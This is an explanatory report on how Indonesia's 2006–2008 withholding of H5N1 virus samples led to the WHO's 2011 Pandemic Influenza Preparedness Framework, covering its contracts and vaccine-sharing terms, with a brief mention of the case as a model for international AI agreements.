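# Trading safety cooperation for shared benefits: pathogen access and benefit-sharing as a model for AI agreements

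## Why virus samples and vaccines became one bargain

Under access and benefit-sharing (ABS), the provider of a biological resource grants access to it in return for a share of what others make from it. The idea comes from environmental law, where the resource might be a medicinal plant that a foreign company wants to study. Since late 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), governments have bargained over a version for dangerous pathogens. Countries that detect an outbreak would share the virus, and the countries and companies that make vaccines would share the vaccine. For pandemic influenza, governments agreed on a working system in 2011, the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework). The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 calls for a similar system for other pathogens, but governments are still negotiating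 the annex that would set its rules.

Before 2006, countries' access to vaccines was not tied to the sharing of virus samples. Laboratories shared samples with one another as a scientific courtesy, and vaccines went to the countries that could pay for them.

### What the samples are for

Influenza viruses change constantly. Small mutations alter the surface protein that antibodies recognise, so an old vaccine can stop working. Two different influenza A viruses can also infect the same cell and exchange whole gene segments, which may produce a virus that hardly anyone is immune to. *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* (Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox, 2018) reports that the vaccine the US military used in 1947 gave no significant protection, because the virus then circulating differed too much from the one in the vaccine. Laboratories therefore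 need fresh samples from patients.

Laboratories use virus samples to judge risk. In 1997 a laboratory in Hong Kong received a specimen from a child with a fatal respiratory illness, containing an influenza A virus that its reagents could not identify. It sent the virus to colleagues in the Netherlands, Atlanta, London and Memphis, who found that it was H5N1, a bird virus. The outbreak infected 18 people and killed six. Investigators traced the virus to poultry and advised the government to slaughter every chicken in Hong Kong. *Order Without Intellectual Property Law* (Kapczynski 2017) reports that the slaughter killed 1.5 million birds in four days and effectively ended the outbreak in the city. No vaccine was used. WHO's *Virus sharing* notes that laboratories also use samples to update test kits and to check whether a virus has become resistant to drugs.

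Such judgments remain rough. The WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each have a tool that scores an animal virus by how likely it is to cause a pandemic and how severe that pandemic might be. Hay and McCauley (2018) caution in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* that these tools predict little, since nobody knows exactly which changes would let a bird virus spread efficiently between people.

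The other use is to make vaccines. In 1968 the Hong Kong laboratory sent another unfamiliar virus to London, where scientists classified it as a new subtype, H3N2. The WHO then had its centres in London and Atlanta distribute the virus to vaccine manufacturers. Laboratories usually have to modify a virus first to get a "seed strain" that grows well in industrial conditions. Seasonal vaccines take six to eight months to go from the choice of virus to distribution, and nobody can be certain what a pandemic vaccine should contain until the pandemic virus has appeared. A delay in sharing the sample can therefore delay the vaccine.

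The two uses of a virus sample benefit people differently. Every country can act on the same warning without taking anything from another, but a dose of vaccine protects one person, and in a pandemic there may be too few doses. Because the same vial can serve both purposes, a government that wants a say over the vaccine may have no way to get one except by withholding the vial, which also deprives other countries of the warning.

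### How viruses moved before 2007

Most influenza samples travelled through the WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISN), renamed the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) in 2011. The network started in 1952 with 26 laboratories. By 2018 it had grown to 152 institutions in 113 countries, according to *The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (Zhang and Wood, 2018).

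National laboratories collect nose and throat swabs from doctors and hospitals, test them for influenza and make a first analysis. They forward typical viruses, and any unusual ones, to a few better-equipped WHO Collaborating Centres. Twice a year, experts from the centres and elsewhere in the network meet without manufacturers to recommend strains for the next seasonal vaccines. Laboratories in or close to the network then prepare seed strains. For decades, manufacturers received these free of charge and owed nothing in return.

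Very few formal rules governed this. Hay and McCauley, who have both headed the network's London centre, describe a "largely informal autonomous trust-based system". When the network began making a separate vaccine recommendation for the southern hemisphere in the 1990s, its scientists made the decision without a directive from governments. The scientists whom Kapczynski interviewed said they took part because they were committed to public health, were interested in the science and wanted professional credit. Governments paid for the network's laboratories, which cost an estimated $56 million a year.

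No treaty obliged any country to take part. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, also doubts that more than fifty years of sharing had created a duty under customary international law. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and the network had operated with hardly any reference to law. A country that stopped sending viruses would therefore probably not have broken a legal obligation.

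Governments also had unequal reasons to keep sharing virus samples. Those that vaccinated against seasonal flu got a vaccine each year that matched the viruses in circulation. Countries without seasonal vaccination received warnings of pandemic strains and some training for their scientists, and many of them had more pressing health problems to pay for. National laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa in particular tended to have less money for influenza work. Hay and McCauley report that after H5N1 returned in 2003 and governments began to plan for a pandemic, it was mainly countries without seasonal vaccination that questioned whether the system was fair.

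### Who could make the vaccine

The doubts about fairness had much to do with where vaccines were made. In September 2006, WHO's *Global pandemic influenza action plan to increase vaccine supply* put the world's production capacity at 350 million doses of seasonal vaccine a year. Most of that capacity was in nine industrialised countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and five in western Europe.

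In a pandemic, these factories would switch to the new virus. A seasonal vaccine at that time contained three strains and a pandemic vaccine needs only one, so the same plants could in principle fill three times as many doses. With the expansion companies had already planned, the WHO expected them to be able to make at most 2.34 billion doses a year by 2008 or 2009, for a world population of 6.7 billion. But H5N1 grew poorly in the hens' eggs that manufacturers used, which cut the maximum to 500 million doses, and each person would probably need two. That would have protected 250 million people in a year, less than 4 percent of the world's population.

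Many industrialised countries were already securing H5N1 vaccine for their own populations. Seasonal flu vaccine cost poorer countries $3 to $7 a dose, a price the WHO regarded as a barrier to its use. So a country with an outbreak gave away the virus, manufacturers received the seed strain for free, and the country then had to compete with much richer buyers for the vaccine.

Production has grown a great deal since. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* (Sparrow, Wood and colleagues, 2021) estimates that manufacturers could make 8.31 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in a year. This best case assumes that the new virus grows as well as seasonal strains and that every plant can switch at once. The location of production has changed less. High-income countries, with 16 percent of the world's people, had 80 percent of the pandemic capacity in 2019.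 Low-income countries and the WHO's African region had no plants. More doses would shorten the wait for everyone, but most countries would still depend on vaccine made elsewhere.

### What international law required

A government that wanted to set conditions on sharing its viruses could find support in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Developing countries rich in plant and animal species had complained that foreign companies took biological material, turned it into profitable products and shared nothing with the people who had looked after it. In response, the convention recognised that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources. Anyone who wants to use such a resource needs the country's "prior informed consent", meaning that the government knows the intended use and agrees to it beforehand. The provider and user must also settle "mutually agreed terms",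 which can give the provider a share of the profits or products.

The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary agreement of 2010, set out these principles in more detail. Where a country's own law demands it, users must obtain consent before taking genetic resources, and they must share the benefits on agreed terms. The protocol does not expressly mention sequence data, the genetic code of an organism in digital form. This is a large gap, because laboratories can now often work from the code without a physical sample. After China released virus sequences from the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, scientists used them to build a candidate vaccine virus within a few weeks.

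Whether the convention covers viruses is disputed. Its definition of genetic material includes anything "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, and a flu virus seems to fit. Fidler argues that a flu virus does not fit the convention's purpose. The drafters in 1992 wanted to reward countries for conserving and cultivating their biological wealth. Indonesia had not cultivated H5N1, which had invaded the country, and wanted to get rid of it. The convention's own member states had discussed bird flu as a threat to biodiversity. This is a serious objection to the legal claim, but governments have legislated anyway. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, examined the laws of all 193 UN member states and found that 93 have binding access and benefit-sharing rules that cover pathogens. Foreign laboratories have to deal with these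 rules in those countries, whether or not the drafters meant the convention to cover viruses.

Health law, by contrast, supported sharing samples, though less firmly than many people supposed. The International Health Regulations are a binding WHO treaty on the international spread of disease. The 1969 version did not cover influenza. The revised version, which came into force in June 2007, requires states to give the WHO "public health information" about any event that might constitute an international emergency, but it does not say whether this includes samples.

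Fidler sets out two readings of the duty to report information under the regulations. On the broad reading, which the United States defended in 2007, a duty to report on a dangerous virus makes little sense without a duty to share the virus, since outsiders cannot assess the risk from a description. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, had also urged countries in a 2006 resolution to send in biological materials. On the narrow reading, information means facts and knowledge. The regulations list what states must report, including laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths, and no item on the list is a physical specimen. Another article deals separately with the transport of "biological substances". An early draft required states to hand over "materials and samples" after a suspected deliberate release, but the negotiators dropped that provision.

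The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, although Geng and Yu still call the question controversial. Even the broad reading would not have settled the dispute because, as Fidler presents it, it obliges states to share samples for judging risk but leaves them free to negotiate over vaccines. The government of the country with the outbreak also physically held the virus, so anyone who needed it had to reach an agreement with that government.

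### Issue linkage and outside options

In the study of negotiation, "issue linkage" means making agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. Suppose Ben's dog barks at night and keeps his neighbour Ana awake, and Ben wants to park in Ana's driveway. Ana has no reason to give up the driveway for nothing, and Ben has little reason to pay a dog trainer. If Ana offers the parking space on condition that the dog stays quiet, both may be better off.

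An "outside option" is what a party can get if it refuses the deal on offer. The better that option is, the more the other side must offer. If a garage around the corner rents out spaces cheaply, Ben can turn Ana down or ask for more than a parking space. If Ana can sleep comfortably at the back of the house, she needs Ben's cooperation less.

Linkage can also put existing cooperation at risk. If Ben used to keep the dog indoors at night as a favour, and only later began to ask for parking in return, a quarrel about the driveway could now bring back the barking. Countries had likewise been sending viruses to the influenza network without conditions for decades. Once samples depended on access to vaccines, a disagreement about vaccines could interrupt the network's warnings.

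Both sides in the influenza dispute had alternatives to an agreement. A country with an outbreak could bypass the WHO and offer its virus directly to a company in exchange for vaccine, an option Indonesia explored. Those who wanted a virus could look for it in another country, because viruses spread. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* gives an example from 2016, when Brazil's access and benefit-sharing laws held up the export of Zika samples. Once Zika reached Puerto Rico, CDC researchers could easily obtain the virus there, which made negotiating with Brazil unnecessary.

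People who study international AI agreements look at this case because AI poses a similar problem. An AI system that one country fails to control could harm people in others, much as an unreported outbreak can. A few companies and countries hold the most capable AI systems and earn most of the income from them, as a few held the vaccine factories. Some researchers have therefore proposed a similar bargain, in which states that accept safety commitments would receive a share of the gains from AI.

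## How Indonesia gained leverage by withholding H5N1 samples

Indonesia confirmed its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005. For the next year and a half, its government sent patient specimens to the CDC in Atlanta and to Hong Kong University, as the WHO influenza network expected. It stopped around the end of 2006, a year in which nearly half of the world's new human cases occurred in Indonesia. The government said it would send no more viruses until developing countries had better access to the vaccines that companies made from them.

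### What Indonesia objected to

Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues gave Indonesia's account in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). One of the four authors was Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister from 2004 to 2009. According to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), which summarises the article, the complaint began with the WHO's own guidance of March 2005. Under that guidance, WHO reference laboratories were not to pass viruses to anyone outside their network without permission from the country of origin, and were supposed to ask permission before publishing results.

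From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without Indonesia's permission or knowledge. Others invited Indonesians to be co-authors only when a paper was nearly finished. In May, eight members of one family in North Sumatra fell ill and seven died, which raised fears that the virus had begun to spread between people. Critics abroad attacked Indonesia for letting only a small circle of researchers see the genetic data. The government then had all its virus sequences placed in a public database. It also began to confirm cases in its own laboratories but still sent samples to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine development.

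Supari had another reason to expect unfair treatment. Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* draws on Supari's memoir of the dispute. In 2005 she tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients and found that richer countries, which had no human cases, were buying up the supply for their stockpiles. Australia and Thailand let Indonesia have some of theirs. She concluded that a vaccine would also go to the rich countries first.

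In late 2006 an Australian journalist told Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO network. Indonesia had not agreed to this. Fidler reports that the WHO also acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of H5N1 viruses from the network, made without the consent of the countries that had supplied the viruses. Most accounts date Indonesia's decision to stop sharing samples to December 2006, though Sedyaningsih and colleagues put it in January 2007.

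Other governments had withheld virus samples before Indonesia did. *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data* (Rourke, 2020) lists several disputes from 2003 onwards. China, for instance, resumed sending influenza samples in 2006 after Margaret Chan, the WHO's incoming director-general, said she would press it to do so. Indonesia went further by announcing its refusal, defending it with a legal argument and stating what it wanted in return.

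### Failed attempts to restart sharing

In early February 2007, the press reported that Indonesia was refusing to share H5N1 samples and was negotiating with the pharmaceutical company Baxter. According to *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (Fidler, 2007), Indonesia hoped for intellectual property rights over the samples and access to any vaccine Baxter made from them. In a joint statement with the WHO on February 16, Indonesia agreed to resume sharing. The WHO supported Indonesia's talks with companies and promised to work on contracts that could make vaccine distribution fairer.

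The two sides immediately disagreed about who should act first. David Heymann, a senior WHO official, hoped to see samples within a week or two. Supari said that sharing would begin only when a new mechanism for access to vaccines was in place.

She also writes that the WHO offered Indonesia a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as it needed that month, but that she declined because she did not want Indonesia to depend on charity. The evidence for the offer is her memoir, whose English edition she withdrew in 2008, citing translation errors. If her account is right, Indonesia could have settled for vaccine within about three months of refusing to share samples. It held out instead for a change in the rules for every country.

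In March, after further talks in Jakarta, Indonesia announced that it would resume sharing. Irwin, in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*, reports that the WHO had promised to revise the rules for its laboratories and explore a vaccine stockpile. The network then received three specimens. WATTAgNet (2007), a poultry industry news site, reported that Heymann complained that the specimens sent to a laboratory in Japan in May contained only fragments of virus. A genetic test could detect the fragments, but the laboratory had no live virus to work with. An Indonesian official, Triono Soendoro, replied that the samples were good enough to show whether the virus had mutated.

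Both statements could be true, because fragments can reveal some mutations, but manufacturers at that time needed live virus to make a vaccine. Samples containing only fragments therefore gave other countries part of the warning while Indonesia kept control of the material for vaccines. The sources do not show whether Indonesia intended this.

### The 2007 Assembly resolution

At the World Health Assembly in May 2007, Indonesia coordinated a draft resolution from developing countries that tied virus sharing to vaccines and other benefits. After last-minute negotiations, the Assembly adopted a compromise resolution on May 23. Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, pointed out that the resolution's title alone showed that the Assembly had accepted the link, since it included the phrase "sharing of influenza viruses and access to vaccines and other benefits".

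WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008) reproduces the text. The Assembly urged governments to keep sharing viruses promptly and recognised "the sovereign right of States over their biological resources". It asked the director-general to do most of the work:

- set up an international stockpile of vaccine for H5N1 or other influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic
- write guidelines for distributing pandemic vaccine fairly and at affordable prices
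- propose ways to help developing countries manufacture vaccine
- have a working group draft standard terms for sharing viruses
- commission a report on patents

Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so Indonesia's success in the negotiation over benefits did not yet oblige any company or rich country to provide vaccine doses.

The resolution did not restore sample sharing either. A working group met in Singapore that summer and failed to agree on standard terms. Soendoro told Reuters that Indonesia had sent the May samples in good faith and worried that "we will be deceived again". In September Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali, without giving up its demands.

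Delegates from about 100 countries met in Geneva in November. In an interim statement, they acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" in the system. They agreed on a way to track every shared H5N1 virus and on an advisory group to monitor the network. Governments would meanwhile share viruses "consistent with national laws and regulations", which Supari took to mean that Indonesia could still assert its rights.

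The draft principles from the meeting show how far apart governments were, with square brackets around the wording they had not agreed on. One bracketed clause would have made virus sharing and benefit sharing either both mandatory or both voluntary. Another would have barred every country, including the country of origin, from claiming ownership of samples it had submitted. A third would have denied benefits, except in an emergency, to those not in good standing with the network.

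### From 2008 to the 2011 framework

Indonesia sent samples again in February 2008. Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* cites a report in *The Guardian* that President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono's reaction to Supari's accusations against the United States had prompted the move. In May the government promised to share virus sequences through a new public database, GISAID. Scientists who use GISAID agree to consult whoever supplied the data before they publish or make intellectual property agreements. CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008) reported that experts welcomed the promise but thought actual viruses would be better. Scientists could learn only a limited amount from sequences alone about how a virus might evolve.

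Indonesia did not go back to sharing physical samples regularly. According to Irwin, it shared no samples with the network in 2009, including of the H1N1 swine flu virus that caused a pandemic that year. By then governments had agreed on much of a draft framework, but they still disagreed about intellectual property and the standard contract. For example, they had not settled whether the contract would bind a third party that received a virus from someone who had signed it.

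Endang Sedyaningsih, the lead author of Indonesia's 2008 article, replaced Supari as minister in October 2009 and was more open to working with foreign scientists. Still, Irwin described a stalemate in the spring of 2010, and Elbe found the main disagreements unresolved that September. Governments adopted the PIP Framework in 2011, more than four years after Indonesia refused to share H5N1 samples.

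### The argument over a duty to share

In an interview with *Nature*, Butler's *Q&A* (2007), Supari said that laboratories in rich countries turned the samples into research papers, patents and vaccines without sharing the benefits. She said Indonesia would share viruses for research, but companies would have to negotiate with it before using them to make vaccines. She wanted every sample to come with a contract setting out these rights.

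The United States and the WHO replied that sharing was already a duty under the revised International Health Regulations. The US delegation told the 2007 Assembly that withholding influenza viruses from the network "will violate the legal obligations" that states had accepted. Chan said countries that did not share would fail the Regulations. Sedyaningsih and colleagues argued that the Regulations cover information but not samples.

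The US argument also had a timing problem, since the Regulations were not yet in force when Indonesia stopped sharing samples. Fidler's 2008 article explains how they might still have mattered. A state that has agreed to a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and Indonesia had accepted the Regulations by letting the December 2006 deadline for rejecting them pass. Critics could therefore say that Indonesia was already undermining the Regulations' purpose of protecting the world from epidemics.

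This argument works only if the Regulations depend on samples, which brings back the dispute over the word "information". In February 2007, Fidler concluded that withholding samples would not violate the Regulations even once they were in force, but his 2008 article left the question open. Rourke sides with Indonesia and adds that governments would not have needed to negotiate the PIP Framework if the Regulations had settled the matter.

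Indonesia's own legal claim was also open to challenge, because the Convention on Biological Diversity had a different purpose. Fidler thought neither side wanted a definitive ruling, since the uncertainty left room for a political agreement. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) warned that if the stalemate continued, threatened countries might take the matter to the UN Security Council, with unpredictable results. It proposed instead a regional stockpile in Hong Kong, with more than 500 million doses of vaccine that richer countries would commit to buying.

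### The charge against "viral sovereignty"

"Viral sovereignty" is the idea that a virus found in a country belongs to that country. Rourke traces the phrase to a 2008 opinion article by the diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett, published online by Project Syndicate as *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*. Holbrooke and Garrett called the idea "dangerous and morally reprehensible" because viruses cross borders and a pandemic could threaten everyone. Lowe, in *Viral sovereignty* (2019), credits the phrase to Supari instead.

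They also wrote that Indonesia had shared samples from only two of its more than 135 patients since 2005. This conflicts with Indonesia's account that it sent specimens from every case until mid-2006 and kept sending samples to the CDC until the end of that year. Their main point does not depend on the number. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people in Indonesia, missing samples could have left other countries less time to prepare.

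Heymann argued that Indonesia was also endangering its own people, since vaccines made without its viruses might not match the strains there. But a well-matched vaccine would help Indonesians only if they could get it, and their access to vaccines was the point in dispute. A Thai representative had raised the same problem at the WHO in January 2007, saying "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die."

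In 2008, Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accepted that access to vaccines was a legitimate concern but objected to linking it to virus sharing. He argued that if countries could charge for viruses, their demands would have no end, and the world might lose its ability to make vaccines. Elbe observes that free sharing also suited the United States, which would get new viruses wherever they appeared. Leavitt's warning still raises a real problem, because a government that gains from withholding samples once has a reason to do it again. But treating the two issues separately had produced decades of virus sharing and very little vaccine for poorer countries.

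### Why the threat worked

Indonesia's bargaining position depended heavily on when it acted. Raveché, in *International public health diplomacy and the global surveillance of avian influenza*, gives the WHO's counts of confirmed human cases:

| Year | Indonesia | Vietnam | World |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2004 | 0 | 29 | 46 |
| 2005 | 20 | 61 | 98 |
| 2006 | 55 | 0 | 115 |
| 2007 | 41 | 8 | 83 |

In 2005 most of the known H5N1 patients were in Vietnam. A year later Vietnam had none and Indonesia had 55, of whom 45 died. Rourke adds that in 18 percent of Indonesia's cases it was unclear whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry, a possible sign of spread between people. Laboratories now urgently wanted to study a virus that had been of little value to the Indonesian government.

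Samples from other countries could not easily replace Indonesia's. H5N1 had been found in 60 countries by September 2007, so a manufacturer could have started from a foreign strain, but Supari understood the Indonesian strain to be more virulent and therefore the best basis for a vaccine. She recalled being "happy" when she learned this, because it gave Indonesia "bargaining power". Surveillance also required Indonesian samples, because samples from Vietnam or Egypt would not show whether the virus was adapting to humans in Indonesia.

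Fear of a pandemic also increased Indonesia's leverage. In 2005, two US senators, including Barack Obama, had warned that bird flu could kill millions and threaten governments around the world. Elbe argues that treating H5N1 as a security threat set off a race for drugs and vaccines that poorer countries expected to lose, and made it clear to Indonesia how badly richer governments needed its viruses.

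For the threat to work, Indonesia also had to control every route by which samples could leave the country. A US Navy medical laboratory in Jakarta had analysed biological samples for decades, and Supari suspected it of passing viruses abroad. Indonesia banned the laboratory in spring 2008. She later told Indonesian laboratories and researchers to stop accepting foreign donations, apparently for the same reason. The government was cutting its own scientists off from foreign partners and money to protect its leverage.

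### Domestic politics

Supari may also have had domestic political reasons for withholding the samples. Hameiri (2014) argues in *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia* that she used the claim of sovereignty in a political struggle within the country. Control over public health in Indonesia had become fragmented, and some of it had moved beyond the national government. On this view, sovereignty was more a tool for particular politicians and officials than a goal of the state.

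Some Indonesian officials interviewed in 2008 thought the minister was using the dispute to distract attention from other failures, and others pointed out that standing up to the West was popular. In public, Supari appealed to national pride by presenting the dispute as a continuation of the struggle against colonialism. She also accused the United States of using virus samples to develop biological weapons, a charge that Elbe calls outlandish.

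Supari's personal ambition cannot explain everything, though. The president backed her position on virus sharing, and Indonesian officials continued to defend it after she left office. Sedyaningsih kept the US Navy laboratory closed when she became minister, even though Supari had removed her from a senior research post in 2008 because they disagreed about foreign collaboration. The complaint about vaccines could be sound even if Supari also benefited from making it. Her motives matter more for the course of the negotiations, because a minister who gains support from a quarrel has less reason to accept an offer that would end it.

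### What the refusal cost

Withholding samples most clearly harmed surveillance. For most of three years, foreign laboratories received few viruses from Indonesia, the country with the most human deaths from H5N1. Indonesia also became slower to report cases and tended to release notifications in batches at certain times of the year. Nobody could have known in 2007 whether the missing information would prove disastrous. It did not, because no H5N1 pandemic followed.

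Mistrust spread to other projects. In 2008 GISAID and the US health department said the WHO was withholding about $450,000 in US money meant for the database. The WHO said its rules required an open tender, and Heymann said it had to avoid seeming partial when developing countries already mistrusted it. Some influenza scientists thought the decision made the mistrust worse.

Withholding samples may have done longer-lasting harm to Indonesian researchers. *Leadership without Authority* (Naim, 2016) found that Indonesian scientists and institutions had little part in H5N1 research between 2006 and 2016, especially on vaccines. Naim sees this as a sign of low international trust in the country's research capacity, and partly blames Indonesian bureaucracy. The refusal to share probably made this worse, but the publication record does not separate its effect from these other causes.

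### Who gained

Indonesia itself had gained fairly little from the dispute by 2010, and by Supari's account it had passed up all the vaccine it needed. It was one of six countries that shared $18 million in grants, funded by the United States and Japan, to develop vaccine manufacturing. Fidler describes the grants as an independent effort to improve access, so it is unclear how much Indonesia's refusal contributed to them. Indonesia could also track its viruses through a new WHO system, and it had taken steps to establish a WHO influenza centre of its own.

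Developing countries as a group gained more. They won formal recognition that access to viruses and access to vaccines should be negotiated together, and in 2011 they got a framework that covered both. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia claims wide support for virus-sharing stance* (2008) reports Supari's claim that 112 countries in the Non-Aligned Movement backed Indonesia's position, but Elbe found that no other country had formally refused to share. The others could benefit from new rules without losing their scientific partners or being accused of endangering the world. If Indonesia had cared only about its own supply, it could have accepted the WHO's offer in February 2007, and the other countries would have gained nothing.

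The framework's recognition of sovereign rights may also have made future refusals easier to defend. The framework applies only to influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but Rourke argues that it implicitly recognizes states' rights over all other pathogens too. On that reading, a government that discovers a new virus can ask for something in return for samples, and its position is strongest during an emergency, when delay would do other countries the most harm.

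## How the 2011 influenza framework turned the demand into contracts and payments

Governments were still negotiating the rules for sharing viruses and vaccines when the H1N1 swine flu pandemic began in the spring of 2009. According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, Collaborating Centres in the WHO influenza network received the virus and within days passed it to the laboratories that prepare seed strains.

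### Who got vaccine in 2009

Richer countries got more of the vaccine and got it sooner. Manufacturers filled the orders of paying governments first, and some governments kept vaccine at home. Australia told the manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting doses to the United States. Canada gave its contract to a Canadian company because it feared other governments would block exports. The United States had promised to donate vaccine, but when production problems caused shortages, it said Americans at high risk would come first.

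Countries that could not buy vaccine depended on donations from companies and governments. The WHO collected these donations and distributed 78 million doses. One dose was enough to protect a person against this virus, as Sparrow and colleagues note, so the donations could cover little more than 1 percent of the world's population. Donors could also wait to see how much vaccine they had left over before giving any away.

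The World Health Assembly adopted the PIP Framework on May 24, 2011. It was meant to secure vaccine for poorer countries before a pandemic began, while companies still wanted something from the WHO. Like other Assembly resolutions, it does not legally bind governments. The binding obligations come from two standard contracts, Standard Material Transfer Agreements 1 and 2 (SMTA1 and SMTA2) (Rourke 2019, *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*).

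### Following one virus

Suppose a hospital in Cambodia treats a farmer for H5N1. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), Cambodia's national laboratory "should", as far as feasible, promptly send samples from this and every other case to a WHO laboratory of its choice. Cambodia can refuse, because the framework says only "should". The national laboratory must also try to send viable material, not just fragments like those Indonesia sent in 2007. Cambodia may offer the virus directly to a company, as Indonesia had considered doing, provided the WHO laboratories get it as a priority.

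When Cambodia sends the sample, it consents to the sample being passed on to later users under the standard contracts. Without this general consent, the Convention on Biological Diversity might require separate negotiations with each user.

If the sample goes to London, it travels under SMTA1, the contract for transfers within the influenza network. Only influenza laboratories that WHO has designated or recognised can use this contract. A public online system records where the material goes. The London laboratory must send Cambodia a summary of its results, and more detail on request. These tracking and reporting rules address Indonesia's complaint that findings were presented without its knowledge. In a pandemic, WHO's director-general may relax the tracking rule for the pandemic strain so that record-keeping does not slow the network.

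The London laboratory then turns the virus into a seed strain for vaccines. The seed strain still counts as covered material, so a company cannot avoid the framework by asking for it instead of the original sample. The WHO must make seed strains available to all vaccine manufacturers without preference, and to laboratories in Cambodia and other member states at the same time.

A manufacturer that wants the strain must sign SMTA2, a contract with the WHO. It may then pass the virus only to others who have signed a contract with the WHO. This rule settled the negotiators' disagreement about third parties. The contract generally leaves the company free to seek patents on its products.

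Cambodia is not a party to SMTA2. Rourke points out that neither contract creates a binding agreement between the country that supplied a virus and the company that uses it. The framework instead gave the WHO the contractual rights that Supari had wanted for supplying countries. The company must supply vaccine to the WHO, which would distribute it by health risk and need. Developing countries have priority, especially those with cases and no vaccine production of their own. Cambodia would probably rank high, but so would a similar country that had never shared a virus.

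This spares a small country from bargaining alone with a multinational company, and spares companies from negotiating with every country that finds a virus. However, *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether the WHO has had as much bargaining power as negotiators expected.

### What the companies promise

WHO's model SMTA2 requires makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments:

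- donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it
- reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO to buy at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties
- grant licences without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to the WHO

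A footnote allows the WHO to negotiate the vaccine percentages within a range of 5 to 20 percent.

In *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2026), Adam Strobeyko reviews the contracts that companies signed. Many vaccine makers agreed to donate 8 percent and reserve another 2 percent. Some early contracts had different terms. Novartis promised to donate 10 percent and reserve 2.5 percent, and Sanofi Pasteur promised to donate 7.5 percent and reserve another 7.5 percent.

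Consider a company that makes 500 million doses in the first year of a pandemic and has chosen both vaccine options. What it owes depends on its percentages:

| Terms | Donated | Reserved for the WHO to buy | Left for other buyers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common signed contract (8% and 2%) | 40 million | 10 million | 450 million |
| Model contract (10% and 10%) | 50 million | 50 million | 400 million |
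| Bottom of the range (5% and 5%) | 25 million | 25 million | 450 million |
| Top of the range (20% and 20%) | 100 million | 100 million | 300 million |

The common contract therefore secures half as many doses as the model and the same number as the bottom of the range, but it is better for the WHO than the bottom of the range because more of the doses are free. Strobeyko considers the common terms arguably consistent with the flexibility in the model. The 8 percent donation is consistent, but the 2 percent reservation is below the stated minimum of 5 percent, so the terms fit only if the two promises are treated as a single package of 10 percent.

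The timing of the doses may matter as much as the percentage. The company must deliver the WHO's share as it produces the vaccine. If its first batch is 25 million doses, the WHO gets 2 million of them free and can buy another 500,000, even if richer governments have ordered far more than the company can make. In 2009, donated doses came from whatever was left after richer governments' orders. Because the share is a percentage, it also adjusts to production. If the virus grows poorly and the company makes only 250 million doses, it must donate 20 million and reserve 5 million for the WHO to buy.

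Companies have shown much less interest in sharing technology. Nine early contracts with vaccine makers contained no commitment to transfer it. The model's licensing options do not specify how many manufacturers must receive a licence, and a licence alone does not give a new manufacturer the know-how to make a vaccine. The framework's other provisions mostly call on governments to "urge" companies to transfer technology and charge poorer countries less. Developing countries had wanted to make their own vaccine, but the contracts mainly offer them a share of vaccine made by others.

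Other companies and institutions have lighter duties. A maker of diagnostic tests or other products must choose one commitment, such as donating test kits or supporting laboratories in developing countries. One company reserved 250,000 kits for WHO, and another promised to donate 25 million syringes. Universities and research institutes need only "consider" contributing. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, 29 of the 76 that had signed offered something anyway, usually training. The University of Siena helped run a workshop on laboratory quality and safety for 13 people from 12 countries.

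### How many doses the WHO has secured

By July 2026 the WHO had signed contracts with 17 makers of pandemic influenza vaccine. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), who work for the WHO, estimate in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* that these companies would produce 87 percent of the world's supply in a pandemic. They put the WHO's share at about 11 percent of world production, or around 940 million doses over the first 12 months in the best case. That is 12 times the number the WHO distributed in the 2009 pandemic.

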